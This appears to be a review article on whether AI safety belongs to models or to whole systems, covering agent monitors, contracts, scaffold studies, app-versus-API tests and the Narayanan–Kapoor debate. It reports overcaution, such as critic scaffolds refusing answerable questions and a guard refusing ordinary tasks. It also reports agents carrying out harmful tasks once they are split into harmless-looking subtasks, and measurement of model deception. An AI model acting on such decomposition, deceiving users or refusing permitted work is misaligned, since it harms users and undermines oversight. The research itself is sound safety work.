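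The researchers check combinations only when they arise. Their monitor keeps a map of components that have interacted or plausibly could, and a small language model filters out implausible links. While the agent works, the monitor tracks which components are in use. When all the components in a mapped interaction are active, a safety checker examines the agent's next action before it takes effect.

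With the monitor running, 2 of the 22 failures on AgentDojo still got through (1.27% of eligible cases), as did 1 of the 19 on Agent Security Bench (0.08%). Neither of the 2 on Agent-SafetyBench did. Checking every action let through only one failure across all three benchmarks, but added 80 to 140 seconds per task. The monitor checked only 20% to 34% of actions, so it added 20 to 33 seconds. That is still a long wait for a chatbot user, but it may be acceptable for an agent that works unattended.

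These results probably overstate how well the monitor would work in a product, because its safety checker applied the same criteria that the benchmarks use to score violations. A deployer would not have those criteria and would need a checker that makes its own judgements, some of which would be wrong. With the monitor, the agents completed between 54.5% and 63.3% of the tasks, at least about as many as with exhaustive checking. The study gives no comparable figure for agents without any safety mechanism, so it is unclear how much the monitor reduces task completion.

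All the agents ran on one model, Qwen3-32B, which is far weaker than the best models of late 2026. A stronger model might notice that Bob has no business with the account. But it might also connect two components that a weaker model would never use together.

*Runaway Reaction* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reported in October that downloadable add-ons for agents, called skills, could act harmfully together even when each had passed security vetting and nobody had modified them. Jones and colleagues (2024) found that people can also deliberately misuse a combination of models that are each safe.

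### Contracts between parts

Engineers have long built reliable systems from parts that they check separately. One method is *assume-guarantee reasoning*, in which each part has a contract that sets out what the part needs from its surroundings (the assumption) and what it will do if it gets that (the guarantee). *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) gives the example of an agent that handles refunds. The assumption is that another service supplies valid information about authorised amounts, and the guarantee is that the agent issues refunds only within those amounts.

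Let B be the set of everything the part might do, G the behaviors that keep the guarantee, and Ā the behaviors that occur when the assumption is false. The part fulfils its contract if

B ⊆ G ∪ Ā

The guarantee holds whenever the assumption holds. If the service supplies a wrong limit and the agent pays out too much, the agent has not broken its contract, and the service is at fault.

A system of safe parts is itself safe if every part fulfils its contract and each part's assumptions follow from what the other parts guarantee. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved this for ordinary software in *End-to-end Compositional Verification of Program Safety through Verified and Verifying Compilation*, and a computer checked the proof. They call a program safe if it never does something undefined, such as dividing by zero or using memory it has already released.

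In their example, two modules in different programming languages share a table with ten slots, numbered 0 to 9. One module chooses a slot by dividing a key by the number of slots and taking the remainder. Its contract assumes the number of slots is not zero and guarantees a result below that number. The other module passes it the number 10 and needs a result below 10. The clauses match, so the combined program neither divides by zero nor looks for a slot that doesn't exist. If the second module passed 12 by mistake, the first could return 11 without breaking its contract. Comparing the contracts would reveal the mistake, since "below 12" does not imply "below 10".

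Wu and colleagues also show why a guarantee against only one kind of error can be fragile. A program might divide by zero and then, on the next line, write to an invalid place in memory. It crashes at the division before it reaches the memory error, so it counts as free of memory errors. But a compiler, which translates the program for the machine, may remove the pointless division to save time, and then the memory error happens.

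### Contracts for language models

The health app would have benefited from a written contract between the model and the script. The script assumes that the last sentence of an answer is dispensable, but nothing about the model guarantees that. A better design would have the model put its medical advice in a separate field, which the script must display unchanged. A deployer can prove that a short script does this. If the model fills the field correctly in 96% of its answers to the questions the app sends, the advice appears in 96% of the answers users see.

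If a rewriter replaces the script, neither promise is certain to hold, so the guarantee becomes a probability. Suppose tests show that the rewriter keeps the advice in 98% of the answers it receives. Then at least 0.96 + 0.98 − 1 = 94% of users see the advice, by the same worst-case rule as for two models' refusals.

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes contracts of this kind for agents. Its example is a care-home robot told to visit three rooms. The first layer checks the plan against the instructions and the home's rules. The second checks the surroundings and might block a visit to a room where a medical procedure is under way. The third controls the robot's movements. Each layer's guarantee supplies the next layer's assumption.

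The probability that all three layers work is a product. If the first succeeds in 99% of runs, the second in 98% of the runs where the first did, and the third in 97% of the runs where both did, then the whole succeeds in

0.99 × 0.98 × 0.97 ≈ 94.1%

of runs. Long chains need very reliable parts. With ten layers at 95% each, the product is only about 60%.

Bensalem and colleagues argue that no single safety filter could replace the layers, because some of the necessary information doesn't exist when the agent makes its plan. A filter that checks the plan in the morning can't account for which room will be off limits in the afternoon. Their position paper also lists unsolved problems. The probabilities are hard to estimate because one run of an agent can influence the next, and they can drift as conditions change. Systems of several agents need further theory.

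Contracts also partly answer Spera's theorem. Spera argues that assume-guarantee reasoning addresses a different failure, since neither part in the three-capability example breaks a guarantee. But the contract for the shop's address lookup could include an assumption that no other part can post its results publicly. Adding the second assistant would then violate that assumption, and the check would fail before launch. As with the closure, someone has to think of the danger first. This is hardest for harnesses that update themselves, because they may add a new tool or memory without anyone writing down its assumptions.

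Even a contract that every part fulfils may leave out something that matters. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) gives the example of an agent with a spending limit. A proof can show that every payment the agent records is within budget, but it can't show that the outside service charged no extra fees. The deployer needs evidence about the service itself to rule those out.

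## How much do wrappers change measured safety?

Proofs and contracts show how a combination of parts can fail, but not how much an ordinary wrapper changes a model's test results. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) measured this by putting the same questions to six leading models, both directly and through three scaffolds, and analyzing 60,112 scored answers. Gringras publicly registered the hypotheses and the main analysis before collecting the data, which left less room to pick out striking results afterwards.

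The questions come from four public *benchmarks*, or standard sets of test questions. BBQ tests for social stereotypes with short passages about people from different groups. TruthfulQA tests for common misconceptions. In the sycophancy benchmark, a user states an opinion, and the model should not simply agree. The fourth benchmark combines XSTest and OR-Bench, with 125 requests that a model should refuse and 375 harmless ones that it should answer. "Safe" here means correct by the benchmark's standard, so an answer that repeats a misconception counts as unsafe.

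In a direct call, the model receives the question and answers it. *ReAct*, the simplest scaffold, lets the model write a thought, use a tool and read the result, for up to five rounds. The tools were a calculator, a notepad and a text search of the question, and only about a quarter of the runs used any. The *critic* scaffold has the model answer, then calls it again with instructions to look for bias, flattery and errors in that answer. The model may then revise once.

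In *map-reduce*, one call breaks the question into sub-questions, and separate calls, the *workers*, each answer one without seeing the original question. A final call, the *reducer*, receives the original question and the workers' answers and gives the final answer.

The table shows the share of safe answers for a direct call and the change under each scaffold, rounded to whole percentage points.

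| Benchmark | Direct call | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four together | 75.9% | −1 | −1 | −7 |
| BBQ | 90.8% | 0 | −8 | −8 |
| TruthfulQA | 83.5% | +1 | +4 | −19 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | 74.5% | −5 | 0 | +7 |
| Sycophancy | 33.8% | 0 | +2 | 0 |

On average, ReAct and the critic scored within 2 points of the direct call, a margin Gringras had decided in advance was too small to matter. This is similar to the GPT Store, where customization added about three points to the failure rate. Map-reduce lowered the average safety score by 7.3 points, or about one extra failure for every 14 questions.

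### What the averages hide

The critic's small average effect combines a gain on TruthfulQA with a larger loss on BBQ. Some BBQ passages don't contain the answer, so the right choice is "can't be determined". With the critic, models' accuracy on these questions rose from 96.8% to 98.6%, but when the passage contained the answer, accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9%.

The critic's instructions probably made the models too cautious. In a follow-up, Gringras kept the number of calls at four and varied only how strongly the instructions warned about bias. Mild wording changed BBQ scores by less than 4 points. The strictest wording lowered them by 2 to 22 points across all six models, and the share of answerable questions that models answered with "can't be determined" rose from 9.4% to 31.6%. This counts as a loss of safety on the benchmark, though many people would call it excessive caution.

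Models also responded very differently to the same scaffold. Map-reduce lowered the overall score of Claude Opus 4.6 by 15.5 points and that of DeepSeek V3.2 by 15.1, while Llama 4 and Gemini 3 Pro each gained slightly less than one point. On the sycophancy questions, Opus resisted the user's opinion 49.0% of the time when called directly and 32.2% under map-reduce, a loss of 16.8 points. Llama 4 went from 11.0% to 29.8%, a gain of 18.8. The average across models hardly changed. (Gemini is missing from the sycophancy results because an older Gemini model had answered those calls.)

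One possible explanation is that some models copied the user's politics or opinions into the sub-questions. Opus did this for about half of the items and Llama 4 for about a quarter. When Opus copied them, it resisted the user's view in 18.7% of cases, compared with 46.0% when it didn't. Gringras looked for this pattern after seeing the data, and the user's view may have been harder to resist on those items anyway, so this explanation is tentative.

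Scaffold type explained 0.5% of the variation in outcomes, and the choice of benchmark explained 15.1%. Scaffolds still matter despite their small share. The benchmarks differ in difficulty, which alone produces a lot of variation, and the 0.5% is an average over scaffold effects that partly cancel. For DeepSeek on TruthfulQA, the best and worst of the four set-ups were 47.5 points apart.

### The missing answer options

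Part of the map-reduce result comes from a change in the test itself. BBQ, TruthfulQA and the sycophancy benchmark are all multiple-choice, but the answer options rarely reached the workers. Gringras recorded what each call received in 150 map-reduce runs and found the options in 75 of the inputs to the splitting step. They appeared in none of the 150 inputs to the first worker, at most 3 of 148 to the second and at most 5 of 125 to the third.

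Suppose a passage describes an old man and a young man in a phone shop, and the question is which of them needed help. The passage doesn't include that information, so the right choice is "can't be determined". A worker that receives only "Who would need help in a phone shop?" isn't given that choice and may guess the old man. The reducer receives all the options, but also the worker's guess.

To test this explanation, Gringras put the options back into every worker's prompt and reran 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA on five models:

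| Safe answers out of 200 | Direct call | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options restored | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

Across the five models, map-reduce lost 173 safe answers, and giving the workers the options recovered 103 of them, about 60%. The new prompts also told the workers to consider the options, so that instruction may explain some of the recovery. Longer reasoning doesn't seem to have caused the loss. When Gringras asked models to reason step by step with the question intact, scores changed by −0.4 to +5.5 points.

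People who ask a chatbot for advice rarely supply lettered options, so this part of the loss might not occur in a product. But a scaffold that loses answer options could also lose details that people do supply, such as their age or the medicines they take. A small test suggests that letting the workers also see the original question can be a simple remedy. LangChain, a popular toolkit for building scaffolds, does this in its version of map-reduce. On 50 BBQ questions, DeepSeek lost 4 points with LangChain's version and 28 with Gringras's.

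### Why multiple-choice and open answers score differently

In a separate experiment, Gringras tested the effect of format alone by giving five models 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. MMLU, a general test of knowledge and reasoning, served as a comparison with no safety content.

| Benchmark | Multiple-choice | Open answer | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
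| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| MMLU | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

A list of options can show the model a tempting wrong answer, such as a flattering opinion or a popular myth, that it might not have produced by itself. On an exam like MMLU, the list can help instead, because recognizing a correct answer is often easier than recalling it.

The two formats also need different scoring. A script can read a chosen letter, but a second language model has to judge an open answer, and it may accept a noncommittal reply. The experiment can't separate these causes. A language model checked the verdicts on 30 open BBQ answers and found none too lenient, but no human has rescored the answers.

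Question format can change which model looks safer. GPT-5.2 did better than Opus on the sycophancy questions when they were multiple-choice (57.1% to 42.1%), but worse when they were open-ended (60.0% to 75.0%).

These differences don't explain the map-reduce loss by themselves. Open answers scored higher on BBQ and TruthfulQA, yet map-reduce, whose workers answer without options, scored lower on both. The loss more likely arises when the scaffold breaks up the question and the reducer has to turn the pieces into one of the original choices. In the format experiment, every worker received the full question, and combining three workers' answers barely changed the results. In multiple-choice form, models gave 772 correct or safe answers out of 1,100 with or without the extra workers. In open form, they gave 837 with the extra workers and 843 without them.

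Scoring errors can be as large as the effects under study. Gringras at first used keywords to detect refusals, and in one analysis this method counted 39.3% of the workers' answers as leaking information they should have withheld. When a language model judged the answers instead, the figure was 4.4%. In another side experiment, a script mistook the pronoun "I" for an answer letter, which inflated the gap between two commercial scaffolds from 15 points to 48.

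The main result needs independent replication. Gringras is the study's only author and built the test software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the six models tested. The map-reduce loss remains when Opus is left out, though it falls from 7.3 to 5.6 points, and the software could still bias results toward Opus in ways this check misses. The scaffolds were also simpler than many products, with no document retrieval or long-term memory, and the models date from February 2026. Gringras did not test catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons or deliberate deception by the model.

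### When splitting a task hides the danger

A model that operates a computer can do harm directly, by clicking, typing and sending. In *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested such agents in April on 300 tasks in which the user's request is innocent but carrying it out causes harm. For example, the user might ask the agent to follow the instructions in an e-mail that turns out to be a scam. The researchers ran each task three times and counted it as unsafe if any run ended in harm.

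Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone was unsafe on 73.0% of the tasks. In a scaffold where GPT-5 planned the work and Sonnet carried out the subtasks, the rate was 92.7%. It was still about 91% when Sonnet filled both roles, so using a different model as planner wasn't the main reason for the increase.

To find the cause, Ding and colleagues selected 43 tasks that Sonnet had always refused alone but never refused inside the scaffold. Sonnet was unsafe on 27.9% of these tasks when given the user's original request and on 79.1% when given the planner's list of subtasks. A single step, such as opening a file or filling in a field, looks harmless without the purpose behind it.

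Sonnet couldn't reconstruct that purpose either. When the researchers had it infer the user's request from the subtasks and then act on that inferred request, the unsafe rate was 86.1%.

The 43 tasks exaggerate the typical effect because the researchers chose ones that had shown a difference. Sonnet had refused all 43 before, but it was unsafe on 12 when given the original requests again. The rise of about 20 points on the full benchmark is a better guide to the effect's size, at least for tasks designed to contain a hidden danger.

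This is compatible with the small average effects in *Safety Under Scaffolding*. ReAct and the critic, the scaffolds that stayed within 2 points, kept the question whole. Map-reduce split it and lost 19 points on TruthfulQA, about as large a loss as Ding and colleagues found. Their agent also had less chance to recover, because an agent can't take back a password it has already sent to a scammer, whereas Gringras's reducer receives the original question before it answers and can reject a worker's answer.

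Larger subtasks helped somewhat, but most of the dangerous tasks still went ahead. Of 80 tasks, the planner refused 5 when it had to divide the work into pieces of at most two steps, and 15 when it could hand over the whole job.

### One model in several products

*Not the Same Protector* (Lee, Lee et al., July 2026) compared companies' own apps with direct access to their models. It used a message from an upset person who has hurt their head in a fight. Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok each received the message 30 times through the developer's programming interface (API), 30 through a voice app and 30 through a text app.

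Every answer from the API and the text apps told the person to get medical care. In the voice apps, Claude and Gemini did so in 25 answers out of 30, GPT in 21 and Grok in 10. Voice answers are usually shorter, but length doesn't fully explain the difference. GPT's voice answers had a median of 113 words, nearly the same as the 118 in its text app, yet nine of them left out the advice.

The apps also sometimes asked whether the person was safe or how badly they were hurt, which none of the 120 API answers did. Claude asked in 22 voice answers and 23 text answers, and Gemini asked in 8 voice answers and 28 text answers. A test through the API would therefore have overstated one protective behavior in the voice apps and missed this one.

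The app and the API often ran different versions of a model, so wrappers may not explain all of the difference between their results. The comparison is cleanest for Claude because Lee and colleagues list Claude Sonnet 5 in all three conditions, though its API received a transcript and voice measurements instead of the recording. The study also used only one message.

Some wrappers meant to increase safety can reduce it. In tests for *SAFESHIELD* (2026), the small model Qwen3-4B blocked 69.0% of 200 harmful prompts by itself, but only 52.0% inside NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's toolkit for adding safety checks. The researchers were promoting a rival system, and a larger model might give a different result. Still, a deployer would have noticed the loss only by comparing the wrapped model with the bare one.

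The best kind of check also depends on the model. *RAIL Guard* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted unsafely in 2.4% of cases when the safety check covered only its text, and in 6.8% when the check examined each action before it happened. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash gained little from the text check and needed the check on actions. *EvoSafeHarness* (2026) argues that a strict defense may be essential for a weak model but adds little to a well-trained one and makes it less useful.

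Harness updates can be unsafe together even when each is safe alone, and the choice of harness also affects measured safety. *HarnessRisk* (2026) tested 14 combinations of model and harness and found that models' safety rankings can change substantially between harnesses. In *V³AST-Bench* (2026), which tested coding agents, the harness affected the safety of stronger models more than that of weaker ones. If that holds generally, better models will not reduce the need to test the whole system.

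### Wrappers that raise safety

A wrapper can also make up for weak training. Ding and colleagues added an instruction to identify and refuse harmful actions, then tested it on 50 tasks on which Claude Opus 4.5 had always acted unsafely. Opus's unsafe rate fell from 100% to 50%, and Sonnet's from 98% to 84%. MirrorGuard, a program that corrects an agent's reasoning as it works, lowered a small open model's unsafe rate from 100% to 24%, but it also refused 17 of 36 ordinary tasks.

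*Sysformer* (Sharma, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a wrapper that adapts the deployer's instructions to each user message. A language model represents every word as a list of numbers. The wrapper is a small network that uses the message to adjust the numbers for the instructions before the model processes them. The researchers train this network to make the model refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, without changing the model's own weights.

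They tested it on 30 harmful and 30 harmless requests, comparing it with a fixed instruction to be helpful and safe:

| Refusals out of 30 | Harmful requests, fixed instruction | Harmful requests, Sysformer | Harmless requests, fixed instruction | Harmless requests, Sysformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 10 | 28 | 2 | 5 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3 | 27 | 1 | 6 |
| Mistral 7B | 25 | 30 | 4 | 3 |
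| Llama 2 7B | 30 | 27 | 21 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30 | 29 | 9 | 1 |

The two models that had refused few harmful requests improved most with Sysformer. The Llama models had refused every harmful request, along with many harmless ones. Sysformer nearly eliminated their refusals of harmless requests, but Llama 2 then answered three harmful ones. Even a wrapper built for safety can therefore undo a little of a model's safety training.

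The models had at most 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models have. Each request in the table accounts for more than 3 percentage points. Sysformer also gave little extra protection against jailbreaks until the researchers added examples of them to its training. Because it works on the model's internal numbers, deployers who only have ordinary API access to a model can't use it.

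Another approach is to repair the answer after the model has written it. The workshop paper *Architecting Fairness-Aware LLM Interactions* (Parziale, Pontillo and colleagues, 2027; first appeared November 2026) combines three models. One writes an answer, and a second, the judge, checks it against 15 rules about fairness and respect. If the judge finds a violation, a third model rewrites the answer, and the judge checks it again. The judge doesn't see the user's question, so that the context can't sway its verdict.

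The researchers tried eight arrangements of GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 262 prompts they had chosen for provoking biased answers. Every answer eventually passed, but the loop repeated until the judge passed the answer, so the 100% success rate means only that the loop always ended. The loop averaged 1.4 to 4.0 rounds, depending on the arrangement, and took 144 in the worst case. A deployer would have to limit the number of rounds and decide what users see when the loop reaches that limit.

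The number of violations also depended heavily on the judge. With Claude writing the answers and GPT repairing them, the system found 1,763 violations when GPT was the judge and 445 when Claude was. Parziale and colleagues did not have people check which judge was right, and they did not measure whether the repaired answers were still accurate and useful. Like any other rewriter, the repairing model could remove a medical warning, and a judge that looks only for unfairness would still pass the answer.

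## Is safety a property of the model or of the system?

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that, with a few exceptions, nobody can answer a safety question by looking at a model alone. They reason that the harm a text does depends on who uses it and for what. A model often lacks this context, because people who want to misuse it can hide their purpose. It therefore can't reliably identify which requests to refuse, and measures that act only on the model can't determine whether its use is safe.

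Phishing is their clearest example. A phishing e-mail might mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to click a link. The text is ordinary, and the malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the model never receives. A model would have to refuse to write e-mails at all to refuse every phishing request. Disinformation raises a similar problem, since a propagandist could ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context afterwards.

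In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor break a phishing campaign into steps, such as scanning social media profiles, picking targets and writing personal messages. They argue that no step is malicious in itself and that only the attacker's own code, a scaffold, connects them. One of their steps is getting into accounts with stolen passwords, which a model could surely recognise as wrong. But their general point agrees with Ding and colleagues' finding that splitting up a task can hide its danger from the model.

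Narayanan and Kapoor argue that telling the model more about its users would mean giving it a great deal of personal data, which attackers could then steal. Models also misjudge context that they can see. *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* (2026) tested 12 models on situations in which new information made a normally safe action harmful. The models' tendency to stick with the old action was 17.4 percentage points greater on safety tasks than on commonsense tasks. In many of these failures, the model had correctly predicted the consequences. This is another reason not to rely on the model, but better training might help here, because the model had the information and used it badly.

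### Exceptions and recommendations

The 2024 essay is mainly about misuse, which for Narayanan and Kapoor includes students cheating on homework. They think the argument also applies to accidents and biased output, though less strongly. They make an exception for content that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children, and consider it important to train models to refuse requests for it. Memorised copyrighted text is another exception.

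They first also listed intimate images made without the subject's consent, but withdrew the example after a reader pointed out that a model can't know whether the person consented. The model would therefore have to refuse all intimate images. They think preventing the nonconsensual ones is worth a blanket refusal to generate nudes, but a refusal to write any e-mails would be hard to justify. So even on their account, the case for a model-level measure depends partly on how many legitimate uses it would block.

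Their first recommendation is to put the main defences where attackers use a model's output. Defences against phishing, for example, include e-mail scanners and lists of malicious websites, which work whether a person or a machine wrote the message. They also recommend judging a model by the risk it adds beyond that of existing tools.

The other two recommendations concern *red teaming*, which means deliberately trying to get harmful behavior from a model. Since someone can always misuse a model, they would use red teaming as an early warning of what attackers may soon be able to do. They would also have outsiders lead it, because a developer has a reason not to look for dangerous uses it can't prevent. If it found one, it would have to admit to releasing the model anyway.

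In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan apply similar reasoning to government limits on model releases. They expect such limits to gain a few months at most, because models with downloadable weights trail the best closed models by so little. They would rather focus on protecting hospitals, power grids and other likely targets.

### O'Keefe's reply

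Cullen O'Keefe (2024), who writes about AI and law, replied to the original essay within two months in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*. O'Keefe accepts several of its points but rejects the general rule, arguing that some interventions belong in the model and others in the system or the setting where people use it. Choosing between them takes skill and care, so O'Keefe finds blanket statements against either kind unhelpful.

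The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that they are "not against model alignment", meaning the training of models to behave as intended. They credited it with reducing harmful and biased output and with slowing casual attackers. The two sides still disagree about where to look first. For misuse, Narayanan and Kapoor give the clearer guidance. O'Keefe's case-by-case approach seems a better fit for wrappers, which often undo a model's training without any misuse.

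### A model that lacks dangerous knowledge

A model that never learned something can't recall it for anyone, so ignorance is probably the best candidate for a safety property of the model itself. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this by filtering dangerous material out of the training data. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training meant to restore the knowledge. EleutherAI, a research group that took part in the work, argues that refusal training and input filters can plausibly work only where people reach a model through channels the developer monitors. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the filters.

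Even so, a wrapper can supply knowledge the model lacks, for instance by giving it a search tool. Filtering also withholds knowledge from everyone, including vaccine researchers. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes a design that works at both levels. Training would confine specialised knowledge, such as virology, to a separate part of the model. When a question activates that part, a mechanism outside the model would check whether the user has permission and block the answer if they don't.

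### A model trained to refuse

A model's trained refusals come with it into every product, so AE Studio seems too harsh in calling them "safety theater" because the dangerous knowledge stays in the weights. The company promotes its own method for removing such knowledge. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) introduces two models that have downloadable weights and are trained to follow OpenAI's safety policies by default. OpenAI calls the document a model card rather than a system card because other people will build the systems. OpenAI warns that some of those systems will need extra safeguards to match the protections in its own products, and that determined attackers could retrain the models to stop refusing.

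*Enmo Safety* (2026) points out that most teams that deploy a model can't retrain it, and concludes that safety work has to happen in the wrapper, the part they control. The same fact is also a reason for the model's developer to train it to be safe. PIRG's researchers built their teddy-bear chatbots in 15 minutes, and a product made that quickly may have no protection except the model's safety training.

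Anthropic released one model as two products in June 2026. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems, with some safeguards lifted. Claude Fable 5 went to everyone, with added classifiers that check for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or attempts to copy the model's abilities. The system passes those requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5 made no progress on offensive hacking tasks when Anthropic tested it with the classifiers blocking requests instead of passing them on. Because both products use the same model, this difference in safety comes entirely from the system.

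Yet Anthropic also relied on a model-level result. It measured how often Mythos 5 misbehaved, for example by deceiving users, and inferred that Fable 5 would behave similarly because the two are the same model. The inference is reasonable for deception, which the classifiers don't target, but less exact for cooperation with misuse, which Anthropic's measure also covers and which the classifiers should reduce.

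The fallback depends on the limits of the model that receives the high-risk requests. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete them. If Anthropic replaced it with a stronger model, the same routing rule would protect less. *Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (2026) argues for combining controls on training data, the model's weights and the finished system, because each fails in its own way when used alone.

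### A model whose warnings a script deletes

Nobody in the health app example intends harm, so the misuse argument doesn't apply directly. Narayanan and Kapoor set aside overreliance on flawed medical advice, and say that studying models makes sense there. But the model has no information about the script that will delete its last sentence, just as it has none about the web page behind a phishing link.

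The developer could train the model to put its warnings first. This would help users of this app but harm users of any app that trims the opening of a response. The case for fixing this problem at the system level is that the deployer can read the script and change it, while the developer can do neither.

### Leveson and the safety engineers

Engineers discussed this question long before language models existed. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Nancy Leveson, who has worked on software and safety for decades, wrote that "safety is a system property, not a component property" (quoted in *System safety engineering*, 2014). The trade magazine Control reported that she has also called safety *emergent* because it arises when components interact within a larger context.

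In a column for Communications of the ACM, Leveson describes navigation software that was safe in the Ariane 4 rocket but led to an explosion and the loss of a satellite when engineers reused it in the Ariane 5. Leveson distinguishes safety from *reliability*, which means that a part does what its specification requires. Accidents can result from the way parts interact even when every part is completely reliable. Showing that each component is safe in isolation therefore does not show that the whole system is safe.

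Improving a part can make an accident worse. The textbook chapter *Safety* borrows Leveson's example of a tank of flammable gas. Thicker walls make the tank less likely to burst, but if it does, the pressure may be higher and the explosion more violent. A valve that releases gas in time makes the tank safer even if its walls are thin. The chapter recommends treating machine-learned models the same way, as unreliable parts that engineers can still build a safe system around.

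Much of this applies well to language models. Leveson reports that virtually all accidents involving software come from unsafe requirements, and that the software met those requirements. The health app's script is an example, since it does exactly what its author intended. The AI toys resemble the Ariane 5, because their makers reused models built for adults in products for three-year-olds. The harness updates that Zhang and colleagues tested caused harm when combined, although each was safe alone.

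The analogy is weaker in other respects. In Leveson's field, harm is usually physical, and software causes it only by controlling a machine. A chatbot's text can harm a reader directly, and some text is harmful in any product that displays it. Unlike a valve, a language model can also recognise and refuse some dangerous requests.

Engineers normally know which rocket or plant a part is for. By contrast, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicts that leading models will often be deployed widely, with many people using them in open-ended ways. The developer has no single system to analyse, which makes model-level evidence less conclusive. It also makes model-level training more valuable, because the model is the one part that all the products built on it share.

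Leveson also distrusts numerical estimates of safety. Virtually every accident Leveson studied involved a system whose risk assessment had shown that the accident could not or would not happen. That concern applies to rare disasters with causes nobody anticipated. But missing medical warnings are common enough that a deployer can count them by running the finished app a thousand times.

Aviation, a field with long experience of these problems, assesses safety at the level of both the component and the whole. Rushby notes in *Emergent Misbehavior* that the US aviation regulator certifies only complete airplanes and engines. A component like an engine can therefore have its own certificate, but the airplane still needs one too.

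Studying the whole system does not guarantee safety either. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) leaves open whether Leveson's method of analysing accidents will be useful for AI. It warns that the more detailed such an analysis is, the more easily people may mistake passing it for being safe.

### Insufficient or uninformative?

People on both sides sometimes confuse two claims: that model evaluations aren't enough to show that a product is safe, and that they tell us little about the product. Narayanan and Kapoor make only the first claim about safety, and say explicitly that red teaming isn't useless. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly warns that benchmark results "alone cannot reliably predict real-world utility or risk". In a slide in *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan makes a stronger claim about usefulness, stating that model evaluation doesn't tell us if products are useful.

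The GPT Store comparison by Rodriguez and colleagues supports the first claim and contradicts the second. The custom chatbots broke a rule in 96% of the cases where GPT-4 did, and in 10% of the cases where it didn't. Testing the base model therefore predicted the chatbots' behavior very well, but a deployer who relied on that test alone would have missed the cases where only the chatbot broke a rule.

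For other properties, the second claim is close to the truth. Professional personas sharply reduce how often models acknowledge being an AI, so a rate measured without a persona is a poor predictor of the rate in a product that uses one. The health app's model test is likewise a poor guide to the warnings its users see. Model tests are probably most informative about behavior that wrappers rarely affect, and least informative about statements that wrappers can easily remove or suppress.

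A test that finds a dangerous ability is also more conclusive than one that doesn't. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that evaluations can establish a lower bound on what a model can do, but not an upper bound. If a test shows that a bare model can plan a cyberattack, every product built on it needs a safeguard against that. But if the test finds no such ability, a scaffold with better tools might still bring it out. Barnett and Thiergart call evaluations valuable but advise against making them the main way to ensure safety.

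Some useful model tests are still missing. A July 2026 article in CTC Sentinel, the journal of West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, criticized the apparent lack of plans to measure systematically how leading models respond to requests for help with terrorism. It distinguishes whether a model has dangerous knowledge from how it responds to such a request. Good results on such a test wouldn't show that any product is safe, but if a model readily agreed to help, every deployer would have a reason to add protection or choose another model.

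## How can a whole system be tested and its safety argued?

A deployer can test the finished product, including everything built around the model. In *Measuring What Matters*, Goh, Khoo and colleagues (2025) describe how they did this for two public-facing chatbots at GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency.

Goh and colleagues' method starts with a list of risks for one particular product. A maker of aircraft parts may not worry much about hateful content, but wrong technical answers from its chatbot could be dangerous. For a companion chatbot, the priorities are reversed. To make the list, they suggest starting from published risk lists and relevant laws, asking how each risk would arise in this product, and having legal, technical and product staff check the result. They would split a risk into finer types only if the types need different remedies.

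GovTech's own list covers undesirable content (such as hate speech), specialised advice (legal, financial or medical), and political content that could make the public service look partisan. One of its medical test questions is whether it is safe to take Panadol with an antihistamine. Some tests do not apply to some products. The medical ones, for example, would not apply to a chatbot that teaches biology, because it is supposed to discuss medical subjects.

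The health app needs a different list because it exists to answer medical questions. Its deployer might include failures such as leaving out advice to see a doctor, changing a dose during rewriting, and dropping hedges.

### Testing what the user gets

Goh and colleagues write test questions that resemble what real users would type, including some in Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. They send the questions to a single interface for the whole application and judge only the answers it returns. The safety score is the share of answers judged safe.

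The pilot used 1,600 basic prompts, plus 33,600 more that the team made by combining these with known attack templates. The two chatbots responded quite differently because their configurations and purposes differed. The tests revealed problems early enough for the teams to fix them before release. Unlike the GPT Store comparison, the paper can't show how much the wrappers contributed, because it gives no scores or comparison with the underlying models.

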